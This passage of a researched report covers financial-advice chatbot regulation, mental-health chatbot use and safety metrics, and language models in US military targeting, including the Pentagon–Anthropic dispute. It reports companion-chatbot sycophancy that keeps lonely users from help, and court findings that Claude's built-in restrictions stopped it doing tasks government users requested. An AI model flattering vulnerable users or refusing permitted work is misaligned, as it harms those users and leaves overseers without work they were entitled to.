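The FCA responded on 19 October in *Building the future of finance in the age of AI*, a speech by its chief data officer, Rusu (2026). According to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026), the FCA was taking six of the seven recommendations into its existing work. Rusu asked the providers of general chatbots for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" when their tools discuss money, but set no deadline. The FCA published examples of good practice for the firms it regulates, without creating new requirements. It also said it would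 work with AI companies on how agents should prove their identity and authority. Rusu added that firms' reports of major incidents should include significant AI failures and near misses. These reports could eventually show how regulated firms' systems fail, but they would not cover conversations with ChatGPT.

Professional Adviser's *FCA: Boundary between regulated and unregulated AI financial advice becoming blurred* (2026) reports that Rusu said the answer was "not simply to expand our remit" but to make the existing boundary clear. Three days later the FCA's head of consumer investments, Sara Woodroffe, ruled out campaigning for a change in the law, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026). The extra powers Mills had in mind therefore look unlikely.

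Disclaimers could correct the mistaken belief that AI-generated financial information is regulated, which 44% of young investors held in the FCA's July survey. Disclaimers are less likely to change what people do with an answer, because many of those who would act on AI alone already know that it can be wrong.

### The American rules

US law also regulates activities and has no separate licence for AI. Under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, anyone in the business of advising others about securities for compensation generally has to register as an adviser with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or a state, and owes clients a fiduciary duty, meaning a duty to act in their best interest. The Act excludes genuine publishers, and in 1985 the Supreme Court applied that exclusion to a newsletter because its advice was impersonal. A connected chatbot that answers questions about the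 user's own portfolio therefore has a weaker claim to the exclusion than one that makes general remarks about the stock market, as a newsletter does. The Act does not cover advice about budgeting or credit-card debt, because such advice does not concern securities.

FINRA, the American securities industry's self-regulatory body for brokers, told its members in June 2024 that its existing rules apply to generative AI as to any other technology. A broker that uses a model must still supervise it and is responsible for what it tells customers. FINRA's rules bind only its members, so they cover a chatbot that a broker offers but not one that a consumer uses independently. In 2023 the SEC proposed a rule to stop brokers and advisers from using predictive technology in ways that put their own interests ahead of their clients', but it withdrew the proposal in June 2025. Mills summarizes the American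 approach by saying that the federal government prefers light regulation, sector regulators rely on existing rules, and states are passing a growing variety of laws.

### Access and redress

Supporters of these tools point out that few people get financial advice. Only 9% of British consumers use a traditional adviser, according to Mills, and about £300 billion sits in low-interest accounts. Each extra percentage point of interest would earn savers £3 billion a year, and even a simple model could tell them that better accounts exist. Wealth and advice firms welcomed the FCA's AI review for similar reasons. Investment Week's *FCA's AI review welcomed as opportunity to close 'advice gap'* (2026) reports that they particularly liked the parts about cutting the cost of advice, which could increase their profits.

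In Mills's survey, people who used AI for their finances tended to be younger, employed and on higher incomes than non-users. Many of them may still be unable to afford an adviser, or have too little to invest to interest one, so AI could still give advice to people who would otherwise go without it, but the benefits may reach poorer people last. Mills warns that unequal access to good tools could widen existing gaps, and recommends a trusted public service that uses AI to help people with their finances.

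The objection is that users bear the whole cost of a mistake. A client who loses money through an authorised adviser's bad recommendation can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order the firm to pay compensation. If the firm has collapsed, the Financial Services Compensation Scheme may pay instead. Someone who acts on a general chatbot's answer can use neither route. Only 40% of the consumers in Mills's survey knew that they would have no formal recourse, and 32% of the young investors surveyed by the FCA expected compensation from one of the two bodies.

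How serious this is depends on what people would otherwise have done. A chatbot offers weaker protection than a licensed adviser and has no duty to find out about the client's circumstances. But most of its users would not have seen an adviser. They might have asked a friend, followed an influencer or left their savings where they were, none of which comes with compensation either. For them, a chatbot could be an improvement even if it is often wrong, if its mistakes are no worse than the ones they would have made without it. The danger is greatest for people who would otherwise have paid for advice on a large, irreversible decision, such as cashing in a pension.

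## Chatbots used for mental-health support

People discuss their mental health with several kinds of chatbot, probably most often general ones such as ChatGPT, which they can also use to write emails or plan holidays. Sentio University's *Original Research* (2025), a survey by a Californian school for therapists, quotes users who turned to a general chatbot during panic attacks, when a partner did not answer the phone, or in the middle of the night after a death in the family. Since January 2026 OpenAI has let users connect their medical records to ChatGPT, but without those records ChatGPT can take a diagnosis into account only if the user has mentioned it.

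Companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI offer a character that the user gets to know as a friend or partner. Their makers earn more when users come back often, so the makers have a reason to tolerate sycophancy. A character that always takes a lonely user's side may keep that user away from people who could help.

A few companies build products specifically for mental health on top of a foundation model. The best known is Ash, which the American company Slingshot AI released in July 2025.

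Older programs such as Woebot select replies that clinicians and writers composed in advance, instead of generating them with a foundation model. They can misread a message and give an irrelevant reply, but they cannot invent a new one. Shah, Gupta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating the Clinical Safety of LLMs in Response to High-Risk Mental Health* that much of the favourable research on therapy chatbots concerns these programs. A 2026 review, *Current Landscape of Mental Health Conversational Agents From a Trauma-Informed Care Lens*, covered 28 mental-health chatbots. Sixteen followed rules, nine mixed rules with generative AI, and only one was fully generative. The older studies suggest that people can benefit from therapy exercises delivered by text, but they provide no evidence of how a language model will answer a message that no clinician anticipated.

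### What a purpose-built product adds

A developer building a chatbot for mental health can reward different behaviour in training than the developer of a general chatbot would. People who rate general chatbots tend to prefer answers that feel helpful straight away, but such answers can do harm in therapy. Someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder, for example, may repeatedly ask for reassurance that they locked the door. Reassurance brings a few minutes of relief but strengthens the urge to ask again, so a therapist would help the person live with the doubt. A model can learn to do the same if clinicians write and grade its training examples. Slingshot says that it trained Ash on clinical conversations and with clinicians' feedback, but it has published too little for outsiders to tell how much difference this training makes.

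Crisis detection in general chatbots has become more like that in purpose-built products. A purpose-built product typically runs a separate classifier that scores each message for signs of suicide risk, and it interrupts the conversation to show a crisis line when the score passes a set threshold. For general chatbots, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* describes a plan to pass conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, which follows safety guidelines more consistently in the company's tests. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the company added "safety summaries", short notes about serious warning signs in earlier conversations. Without them, a question about medicine doses could seem harmless even if the user had talked about suicide the day before.

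Mental-health chatbots differ most in whether a person can step in when a user needs help. Lyra Health, which sells therapy to employers, announced a chatbot in October 2025 that refers users it flags as at risk to a care team available around the clock. In the trial of Therabot, an experimental therapy chatbot, researchers monitored the conversations and could step in. The chatbot Ash has no therapist on call and directs people in crisis to outside help.

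OpenAI relies mostly on the user's family and friends. It can notify parents about a teenager's use, and in February 2026 it announced that adults would be able to name a trusted contact. It also has staff who review disturbing chats, but the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes them as a tiny group that cannot keep up. In October 2026, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered a report that the alerts to parents had not worked. The same month, the child-safety group Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after it failed in five areas of the group's tests (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*).

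### How many people use them

The most quoted figure comes from the Sentio survey, in which 48.7% of respondents had used a language model for psychological support in the previous year (Rousmaniere, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Large language models as mental health resources*). The respondents were 499 American adults recruited in February 2025 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys. All of them already used language models and reported an ongoing mental-health condition.

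The figure therefore does not mean that half of people with a mental illness use chatbots for support. Later writers have dropped the condition about prior use. For example, *Generative AI as a de facto mental health provider*, a policy brief, gives a rate of almost 49% "among those with existing mental health challenges". The researchers also did not verify anyone's diagnosis, and people who take paid surveys online are probably more comfortable with software than average.

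Of the roughly 243 respondents who had used a model for support, 63.4% said that it improved their mental health and 9.0% said that they had received a harmful or inappropriate response. Four of them (1.6%) said that the model had encouraged harmful behaviour. Sentio's summary gives this as less than 1%, which is correct only as a share of all 499 respondents. Neither percentage is an error rate per conversation, and people badly harmed by a chatbot may have been less likely to take the survey.

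*Current Real-World Use of Large Language Models for Mental Health* gives a better idea of use among American adults in general, because the researchers balanced their sample by age, sex and race. They found that 24% used language models for their mental health. Compared with other respondents, these users were more likely to be young, male and Black, and had worse mental health. The policy brief cites 37% for the UK and 28% for an Australian sample, from surveys with different questions.

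Young people's use is rising quickly. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21, or about 8.2 million people, had ever asked a chatbot for mental-health advice, based on a nationally representative survey of 1,009 people in November 2025. A similar survey a year earlier found 13.1%, according to The Washington Times (2026).

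The figure for people who have ever asked a chatbot for mental-health advice includes those who tried it once. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* reports that 42.8% of these users asked for such advice at least monthly, or about 8% of all young people in that age range. Nine in ten users found the advice at least somewhat helpful, though only a quarter called it very helpful. These ratings are weak evidence that the advice was good, because people tend to like answers that agree with them.

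The paper also reports that 63.3% of the young users had told nobody about their chatbot use. In *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, a survey of adults who use chatbots this way, 71 of the 111 respondents in psychological treatment had not told their therapists, who therefore could not correct the chatbot's mistakes.

### OpenAI's analysis of its own conversations

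Surveys depend on what people remember and admit, but OpenAI can examine ChatGPT conversations directly. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates how many show signs of serious distress. It covers suicide and self-harm, psychosis and mania, and emotional reliance, which means an unhealthy attachment to the chatbot at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations.

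For each area, the company wrote a detailed guide to the warning signs and to good and bad replies, and had outside clinicians review it. It used these guides to estimate how often the signs appear in users' conversations. It also trained a new version of GPT-5, released on 3 October, to follow the guides.

OpenAI then compared versions by estimating the change in live traffic and by having an automated grader score answers to more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations in each area. Psychiatrists and psychologists also rated more than 1,800 answers from the new model and older ones.

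| | Suicidal planning or intent | Psychosis or mania | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weekly users showing signs | 0.15% | 0.07% | 0.15% |
| People, at 800 million weekly users | 1.2 million | 560,000 | 1.2 million |
| Share of messages showing signs | 0.05% (includes implicit signs) | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| Automated test score, GPT-5 of August 2025 | 77% | 27% | 50% |
| Automated test score, GPT-5 of October 2025 | 91% | 92% | 97% |
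| Fall in undesired answers in live traffic | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall in undesired answers compared with GPT-4o, rated by clinicians | 52% | 39% | 42% |

The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* gives the number of users who show signs related to suicide and the number who show signs of psychosis. The same arithmetic gives the number for the third area. The three numbers cannot be added together because one person may show signs in more than one area.

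The test scores rose a great deal, but how much depends on the measure. In the psychosis and mania test, the failure rate measured by the automated grader fell by almost 90%, from 73% to 8%, while clinicians found only 39% fewer undesired answers. The clinicians compared the new model with the older GPT-4o, so the two results may be compatible. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) also reports smaller gains on two self-harm tests. Scores rose from 87.4% to 93.3% when users expressed an intention to hurt themselves, and from 80.5% to 89.0% when they asked for instructions.

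OpenAI chose conversations in which its models were likely to fail, and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic, so a score of 91% does not mean that 9% of suicidal users got a bad answer. Pairs of clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time on whether an answer was desirable, so a high score from the automated grader does not guarantee that clinicians would approve of the answers.

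OpenAI's later updates focus on the model's answers. The safety summaries of May 2026 improved safe responses by 39% in tests of suicide and self-harm risk that emerged across several conversations, using the then-default model, GPT-5.5 Instant. In September the company released MentalHealthBench, an open set of test conversations developed with more than 80 licensed experts. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) put ChatGPT's users at more than a billion a week. If the share of users showing signs of suicidal planning had stayed the same, it would now amount to 1.5 million people a week, but the February and May 2026 updates did not include new shares.

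### What such data can and cannot show

The analysis shows that even a very small share of ChatGPT's users is a large number of people. OpenAI can also use it to compare one version of its model with the next on real conversations, which no outside researcher can do. It does not show how often ChatGPT fails someone in danger, because OpenAI reported that undesired answers in live traffic fell by 65% but not how common they had been. If each of the 1.2 million people had one such conversation a week, and 10% of the answers used to be undesired, 42,000 people a week would still get one after the improvement, compared with 4,200 if the original rate was 1%.

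The shares are uncertain because the signs are so rare that even a low rate of false alarms can inflate them. If 700 of a million users show signs of psychosis or mania, a detector that finds 90% of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others would report about 1,630 people, more than twice the true number. OpenAI acknowledges that it accepts some false alarms to catch more real cases, but the post gives no accuracy figures for its detector.

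The measured share of chatbot conversations about mental health depends heavily on the definition. McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, ran one classifier over 620,699 ChatGPT conversations that users had agreed to make public. According to epocrates' *Defining mental health use of AI* (2026), 0.21% were about mental health if a real person had to be seeking help for a psychological problem, and 4.90% if any mental-health content counted. The higher figure is unreliable because the classifier wrongly flagged 5% of the irrelevant conversations in a check against 370 that people had coded. Errors at that rate across the whole collection could account for the entire 4.90%.

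Anthropic classed 0.34% of Claude conversations as psychotherapy or counselling. Shah and colleagues applied that percentage to "over 5 billion monthly users" of ChatGPT and estimated that ChatGPT has more than 18 million counselling conversations a month. Five billion people would be most of humanity, so the 5 billion figure is almost certainly a count of visits, which are not the same as conversations.

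OpenAI's figures don't show whether ChatGPT improves or worsens users' mental health. About one American adult in twenty has serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, so a service with hundreds of millions of users will have many suicidal users whether or not it harms them.

Outside researchers have started to get data on real conversations. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the research organisation Transluce anonymised information about how people discuss mental health with ChatGPT and Claude, and Transluce released a dataset based on it in August 2026. For *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026) worked without the companies' help, asking 766 people in the US, UK and Canada to donate their ChatGPT histories and fill in a standard depression questionnaire.

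The 195 people with at least moderate symptoms sought support in 11.3% of the conversations the team checked for it, compared with 5.3% for the others. ChatGPT suggested professional help to both groups about equally often, in 16.9% of health-related conversations for those with symptoms at this level and 16.0% for the others. A language model applied the labels and nobody validated them, so the exact percentages may be inaccurate. The similar referral rates are still worrying, because someone who returns every month with the same despair may look ordinary in any single message.

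The team also tried to identify the people with symptoms from their language alone. Their best model missed about half of them, and two-thirds of the people it flagged did not have moderate symptoms. Explicit statements about suicide are much easier to detect than depression, but a company that scanned everyone's history for signs of illness would misclassify many people.

### The rules

In the United States, whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews a mental-health chatbot before release depends largely on what its maker claims it does. The FDA treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease. It does not review general wellness products, such as apps that offer to help people relax or manage everyday stress. The same model could need evidence from clinical trials if its maker advertised it as a treatment for depression but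 no evidence if it were advertised as "someone to talk to", so companies have a reason to claim less for a chatbot than its users expect from it.

When the FDA's outside advisers discussed generative AI for mental health in November 2025, the agency had not yet authorised any such device. Woebot's maker had closed its app, a scripted chatbot with years of published studies behind it, that June. Its founder largely blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements. General chatbots stayed on the market without authorisation because they do not claim to treat any condition.

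Several states have written their own rules. Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025. Only licensed professionals may offer therapy there. They may use AI for paperwork and other support, but not to make therapeutic decisions or talk to clients as a therapist. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000. Slingshot then blocked its app Ash in Illinois and complained that the law shut out apps like Ash but left general chatbots alone. The complaint has some merit, since people in Illinois can still talk to ChatGPT about their depression because OpenAI does not sell it as therapy.

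California's law on companion chatbots, in effect since January 2026, covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. The operator must have a published procedure for dealing with suicidal users, including referral to a crisis service. Every three hours, it must also remind users it knows to be children that they are talking to a machine. People harmed by a violation can sue. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made. These counts will be useful, but they will not show how many people needed a referral and did not get one. New York has required companion apps to have a crisis procedure since November 2025.

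Britain also considers a product's purpose first. Under February 2025 guidance from the medicines regulator, the MHRA, mental-health software is a medical device if it has a medical purpose and does enough to serve it, for example by tailoring treatment to a patient's symptoms. General chatbots normally do not qualify. The Online Safety Act, which requires online services to protect users from illegal content and children from material that encourages suicide, covers only some chatbots. In February 2026 the government said it would extend the duties on illegal content to all chatbot providers.

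In the EU, software that guides diagnosis or treatment generally needs a certificate from an independent body before it can be sold. The AI Act bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities in ways likely to cause significant harm. Since August 2026 it has also required chatbots to make clear that they are not human. But Shah and colleagues point out that the Act does not explicitly class general-purpose models as high-risk when people use them for mental health. Regulators have so far had more success with privacy law. In 2025 Italy's data-protection authority fined Replika's maker €5 million for processing personal data without a proper legal basis and failing to check users' ages.

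## Language models in military decision support

Armed forces keep most of their software secret, so outsiders have to infer where they use language models from official statements, contracts, budgets, press reports and court records. Official statements are good evidence that a system exists but weaker evidence that it works well, because officials have reason to praise what they bought. Contracts and budgets show what a government buys but not how soldiers use it. Press reports are harder to judge when their sources are anonymous, because readers can't weigh a source's job and interests and have to trust the journalist. Court records from a 2026 lawsuit between Anthropic and the Pentagon contain some facts about the military's use of Claude that neither side disputes.

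### The Maven Smart System

The best-documented system is the US military's Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, draws on official demonstrations, unpublished Palantir documents and interviews in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*.

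Maven puts drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map, along with the positions of friendly forces and civilians. At Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, the system drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has since risen significantly. Project Maven's first director, Drew Cukor, said staff used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it.

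The Pentagon has publicly demonstrated the steps from detecting a target to striking it. An image-recognition model finds a possible target in live video and draws a yellow box around it, and analysts are responsible for checking the labels. A user then selects the object as a target, and an algorithm ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could hit it, based on time, distance and fuel. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result through the same sensors. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in March 2026 that this used to take eight or nine separate systems.

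None of these steps needs a language model. No public evidence shows that Maven's earlier image recognition was a foundation model, and developers often train such software on specialised images for one task. Its error rate would be a poor guide to how often a language model in the same platform makes mistakes.

Maven reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes an official, James Mazol, as saying that the number rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon raised the ceiling on Palantir's contract to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029. Since 1 October the Marine Corps has offered accounts to authorised staff at every level.

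Many of these people may never work on targeting. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Maven now also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting. The Pentagon has not disclosed how many users work on strikes or how many use the language models.

### Where the language models come in

Palantir connects Maven to language models through a layer called the Artificial Intelligence Platform. According to company documents that CSIS reviewed, one tool answers questions about files that a user uploads, another provides assistants that can access the organisation's own information, and a third lets people without programming skills build functions that call a language model. A model also helps staff search a library of rules on sharing intelligence with allies.

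Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the Pentagon's mapping agency, gave Manson the clearest account from a named source of what the models do in targeting. They help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action, and can find patterns over time in thousands of detections from the image-recognition software. For example, an analyst might ask which depots have received more lorries than usual this month. Palantir published a demonstration of a similar workflow in 2023, but it showed planned features in an invented scenario.

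An anonymous official at the same agency told Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. Both numbers concern only speed, and nobody has published the measurements behind them. In the best-known test of Maven, a series of army exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. The published result does not include how often either cell chose a wrong target.

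A language model's mistakes can also be harder to catch than an image classifier's. An analyst can compare a yellow box with the picture underneath it in a few seconds, but checking a summary of 50 intelligence reports would require reading them, which is the work the tool is supposed to save.

### Use in Iran and Venezuela

Officials have confirmed that the US military used Maven in its 2026 war with Iran. At the conference Harper covered, Stanley said that Maven helped to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. The military also confirmed using "advanced AI tools" and said that humans make the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Neither statement specifies what a language model contributed.

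Three anonymous sources told the Washington Post that Maven was helping to find and prioritise targets in real time, and that US forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to a summary of the report by The News (2026). The Decoder summarises reports from the Post and the Guardian that Claude was embedded in Maven, and that the platform suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates, recommended weapons and assessed the legal grounds for strikes.

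These accounts describe the whole platform, so they do not show that Claude chose the targets. Conventional software can rank weapons by stock levels. Comparing a proposed strike with written legal rules seems better suited to a language model, but the Guardian's phrase, "automated reasoning", could also describe an ordinary rule-based program.

The evidence about Venezuela is thinner. Press reports describe US forces using Claude, through a Palantir system, in the January 2026 operation to capture President Nicolás Maduro. Court records partly support these reports. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog's summary of an appeals court opinion, recounts a Pentagon official's complaint that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. An earlier order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's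 *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), dates the Pentagon's use of Claude in connection with military operations to 2024. Neither document describes the tasks that Claude performed.

In US practice, a commander with the authority to engage a target approves the strike, usually after intelligence staff have validated the target and a lawyer has advised on it. The pace of US strikes in Iran raises the question of how thorough these checks were. US forces struck a target every four minutes on average for 38 days, and every 86 seconds on the first day. Reviewers could have spent longer than that on each target, because many teams work in parallel and planners may have prepared targets months earlier. Outsiders cannot work out the average review time per target because the Pentagon has not published how many people reviewed targets or for how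 long.

### GenAI.mil and Agent Network

Most military staff with access to a language model use it for office work. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a portal for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors, with Google's Gemini as its first model. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials added xAI's Grok and a military version of ChatGPT on 31 August 2026. The portal is cleared for sensitive but unclassified data, and the Pentagon expects staff to use ChatGPT there for planning, policy, logistics and administration.

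The boundary between office work and targeting depends partly on users following instructions. Raw Story's *Explosive leak reveals shocking new use of AI in Trump's Pentagon* cites an anonymous Pentagon source who described guidance that staff should not use the tool for decisions on targeting or threat evaluation "without human validation". If the account is accurate, the guidance permits such uses if a person checks the output. Some managers also press staff to use AI. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one official said that nobody on the team could present work without first running it through AI at least once.

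In June 2026, the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a tool much closer to the battlefield. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in several steps) that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds". Palantir and a smaller company, Lumbra, are contractors, and the military commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe are partners. The Pentagon says Agent Network does not select or strike targets autonomously. MeriTalk reports that one of its purposes is "predictive targeting", which could mean anything from forecasting where a missile launcher will move to guessing who will become a threat.

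All of this comes from an official announcement, which shows what the Pentagon intends but not how well the agents work. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, the software executive Vishal Sikka argues that a language model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so it must fail at tasks that need more. This is true when a model gives a short answer to a hard enough problem. Agents can avoid part of the limit by working for longer or by calling conventional programs, and Sikka's argument gives no way to estimate how often they will be wrong about a target.

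Many Pentagon offices are now deploying agents, and a defence intelligence official who was not part of Agent Network told Defense One that governing all of them will be nearly impossible. An agent that one office has tested may use the output of an agent that nobody has tested, and a commander who receives three options in a few seconds can't see where each came from unless the system keeps a record.

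Other uses are at the research stage. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* describes COA-GPT, an experimental system in which soldiers direct AI agents by drawing on a shared map, and the agents help plan a battle. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has studied how decision support could speed up ammunition supply and the 72-hour cycle for planning air sorties. Mistakes in these tasks could still lead to deaths, for example if a unit ran out of shells, but staff would often have more time to notice a mistake than in a strike.

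### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

Until 2026, Claude was the only large language model from a leading company that Maven used. Anthropic was the first such company to put its models on classified US networks. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), its chief executive described their extensive use for work such as intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation.

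Anthropic's contract terms prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In the autumn of 2025, while negotiating Claude's place on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked the company to accept "all lawful uses". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 27 February 2026 to agree, and it refused the day before. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that Congress created mainly to address foreign sabotage.

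One reason was that Anthropic believed Claude was not yet reliable enough to carry out lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could cause. It also argued that AI makes possible a kind of surveillance that existing laws were not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended.

The Pentagon's main reason was that the government, not a supplier, should decide how the military fights within the law. According to Under Secretary Emil Michael, Anthropic had suggested that officials call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. Michael also feared that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. Thayer (2026), writing from outside government in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty for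 the people who depend on it.

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because Hegseth had used two different laws, and the courts reached opposite results. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. Undisputed evidence showed that a deployed Claude model does not change by itself, and that Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. In September, the federal appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold the designation under the other law. The majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the military can't keep using old versions forever. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, adds that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing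 tasks that government users requested, including at a health agency that was using the ordinary commercial model.

Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law covers deception and sabotage, not a contractor that openly enforces its terms. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists as ongoing in November.

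Both sides relied on the fact that nobody can guarantee how Claude will behave. Anthropic feared it would attack the wrong people, while the Pentagon feared it would refuse a legitimate order. At the hearing in Washington, one judge called the model "unpredictable" and another called it a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Changing suppliers does not solve this problem, as the government conceded in the San Francisco case that Claude itself was no riskier than any other black-box model. The government based its argument there on distrust of the company.

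The Pentagon has changed suppliers anyway. Michael told reporters in September that about 90% of classified work had moved off Claude, and that Maven had moved months earlier. Users there now have ChatGPT and Grok. Michael said they liked ChatGPT much better and found Grok faster, but Michael led the Pentagon's side of the dispute and offered no test results. Michael argued more convincingly that relying on a single model had been a mistake in any case, because a supplier can fall behind its competitors.

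Using several models makes the Pentagon less dependent on one company, but it also requires more testing. Each model needs its own tests for each task, and what analysts learned about Claude's weaknesses in Iran may not apply to its replacements.

### Other countries

Israel's army has built a language model, according to a March 2025 investigation by the Guardian with the magazines +972 and Local Call. Unit 8200, the army's signals-intelligence branch, trained it on intercepted Arabic phone calls and messages from Palestinians so that officers could ask questions about the people under surveillance. One source, a former intelligence technologist, was named and had described the project in a public talk, while others were anonymous. The journalists could not establish whether the army had put the model into use.

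Israel's Lavender system scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. It used machine learning, but no public evidence shows that it was a foundation model. Reports of its errors are therefore evidence about how an army used automated recommendations, not about how reliable language models are.

Chinese military researchers have adapted models that anyone can download. Reuters reported in November 2024 that a team with members from the People's Liberation Army's main research academy had used an early version of Meta's Llama to build ChatBIT, a tool for intelligence and operational decisions. The team's published paper is strong evidence that they built the tool, but it is not evidence that troops use it. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but the company had no practical way to enforce this once others had downloaded the model.

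In October 2025 Reuters found a dozen procurement notices from Chinese military bodies that mentioned models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The notices don't show whether the buyers received what they asked for. The same report covered researchers in Xi'an who said their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds. That is about 5 milliseconds per scenario, so unless they ran a great many copies of the model at once, faster conventional software probably did most of the assessment.

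NATO announced in April 2025 that it had bought a version of Maven for its operational command, and its statement mentioned language models. The UK's Ministry of Defence announced a partnership with Palantir in September 2025 to develop AI for decisions, planning and targeting. Both announcements are official statements of intent, and neither identifies the tasks a language model would perform. Most public information about military AI in Ukraine concerns drones that steer themselves and software that recognises vehicles in video. The public information does not establish that a language model proposes targets there.

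### What armed forces must show before fielding

The main American rule, Directive 3000.09, concerns weapons. The January 2023 version defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Developers must verify the software and test the weapon in realistic conditions, and commanders and operators must be able to exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force. Senior officials must also approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding.

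These requirements largely do not apply to Maven and Agent Network because a person formally selects each target. The directive does mention functions such as pointing out possible targets to an operator, but as features of a weapon, whereas Maven is a planning platform that serves many weapons. The rule therefore depends on who makes the final selection, not on how much the software influenced it. If a commander approves 99 of every 100 targets that a model proposes, those approvals still count as human selection, even if the commander hardly examined the targets.

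International law has a similar gap. Article 36 of the first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to check whether a new weapon or a new "means or method of warfare" would be unlawful, but lawyers disagree about whether software that only advises a commander is a means or method of warfare. The UK is a party to the protocol. The US is not, though the Pentagon reviews the legality of its weapons under its own policy.

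According to undisputed evidence in the San Francisco case, cloud providers and the Pentagon ran security tests and independent evaluations of each new Claude model before the Pentagon used it. They gave the model prompts that imitated real tasks and compared its answers with those of other models and of people. Anthropic did not run or supervise these tests. The procedure is sensible, but the court order does not include the pass mark, the number of prompts or the results.

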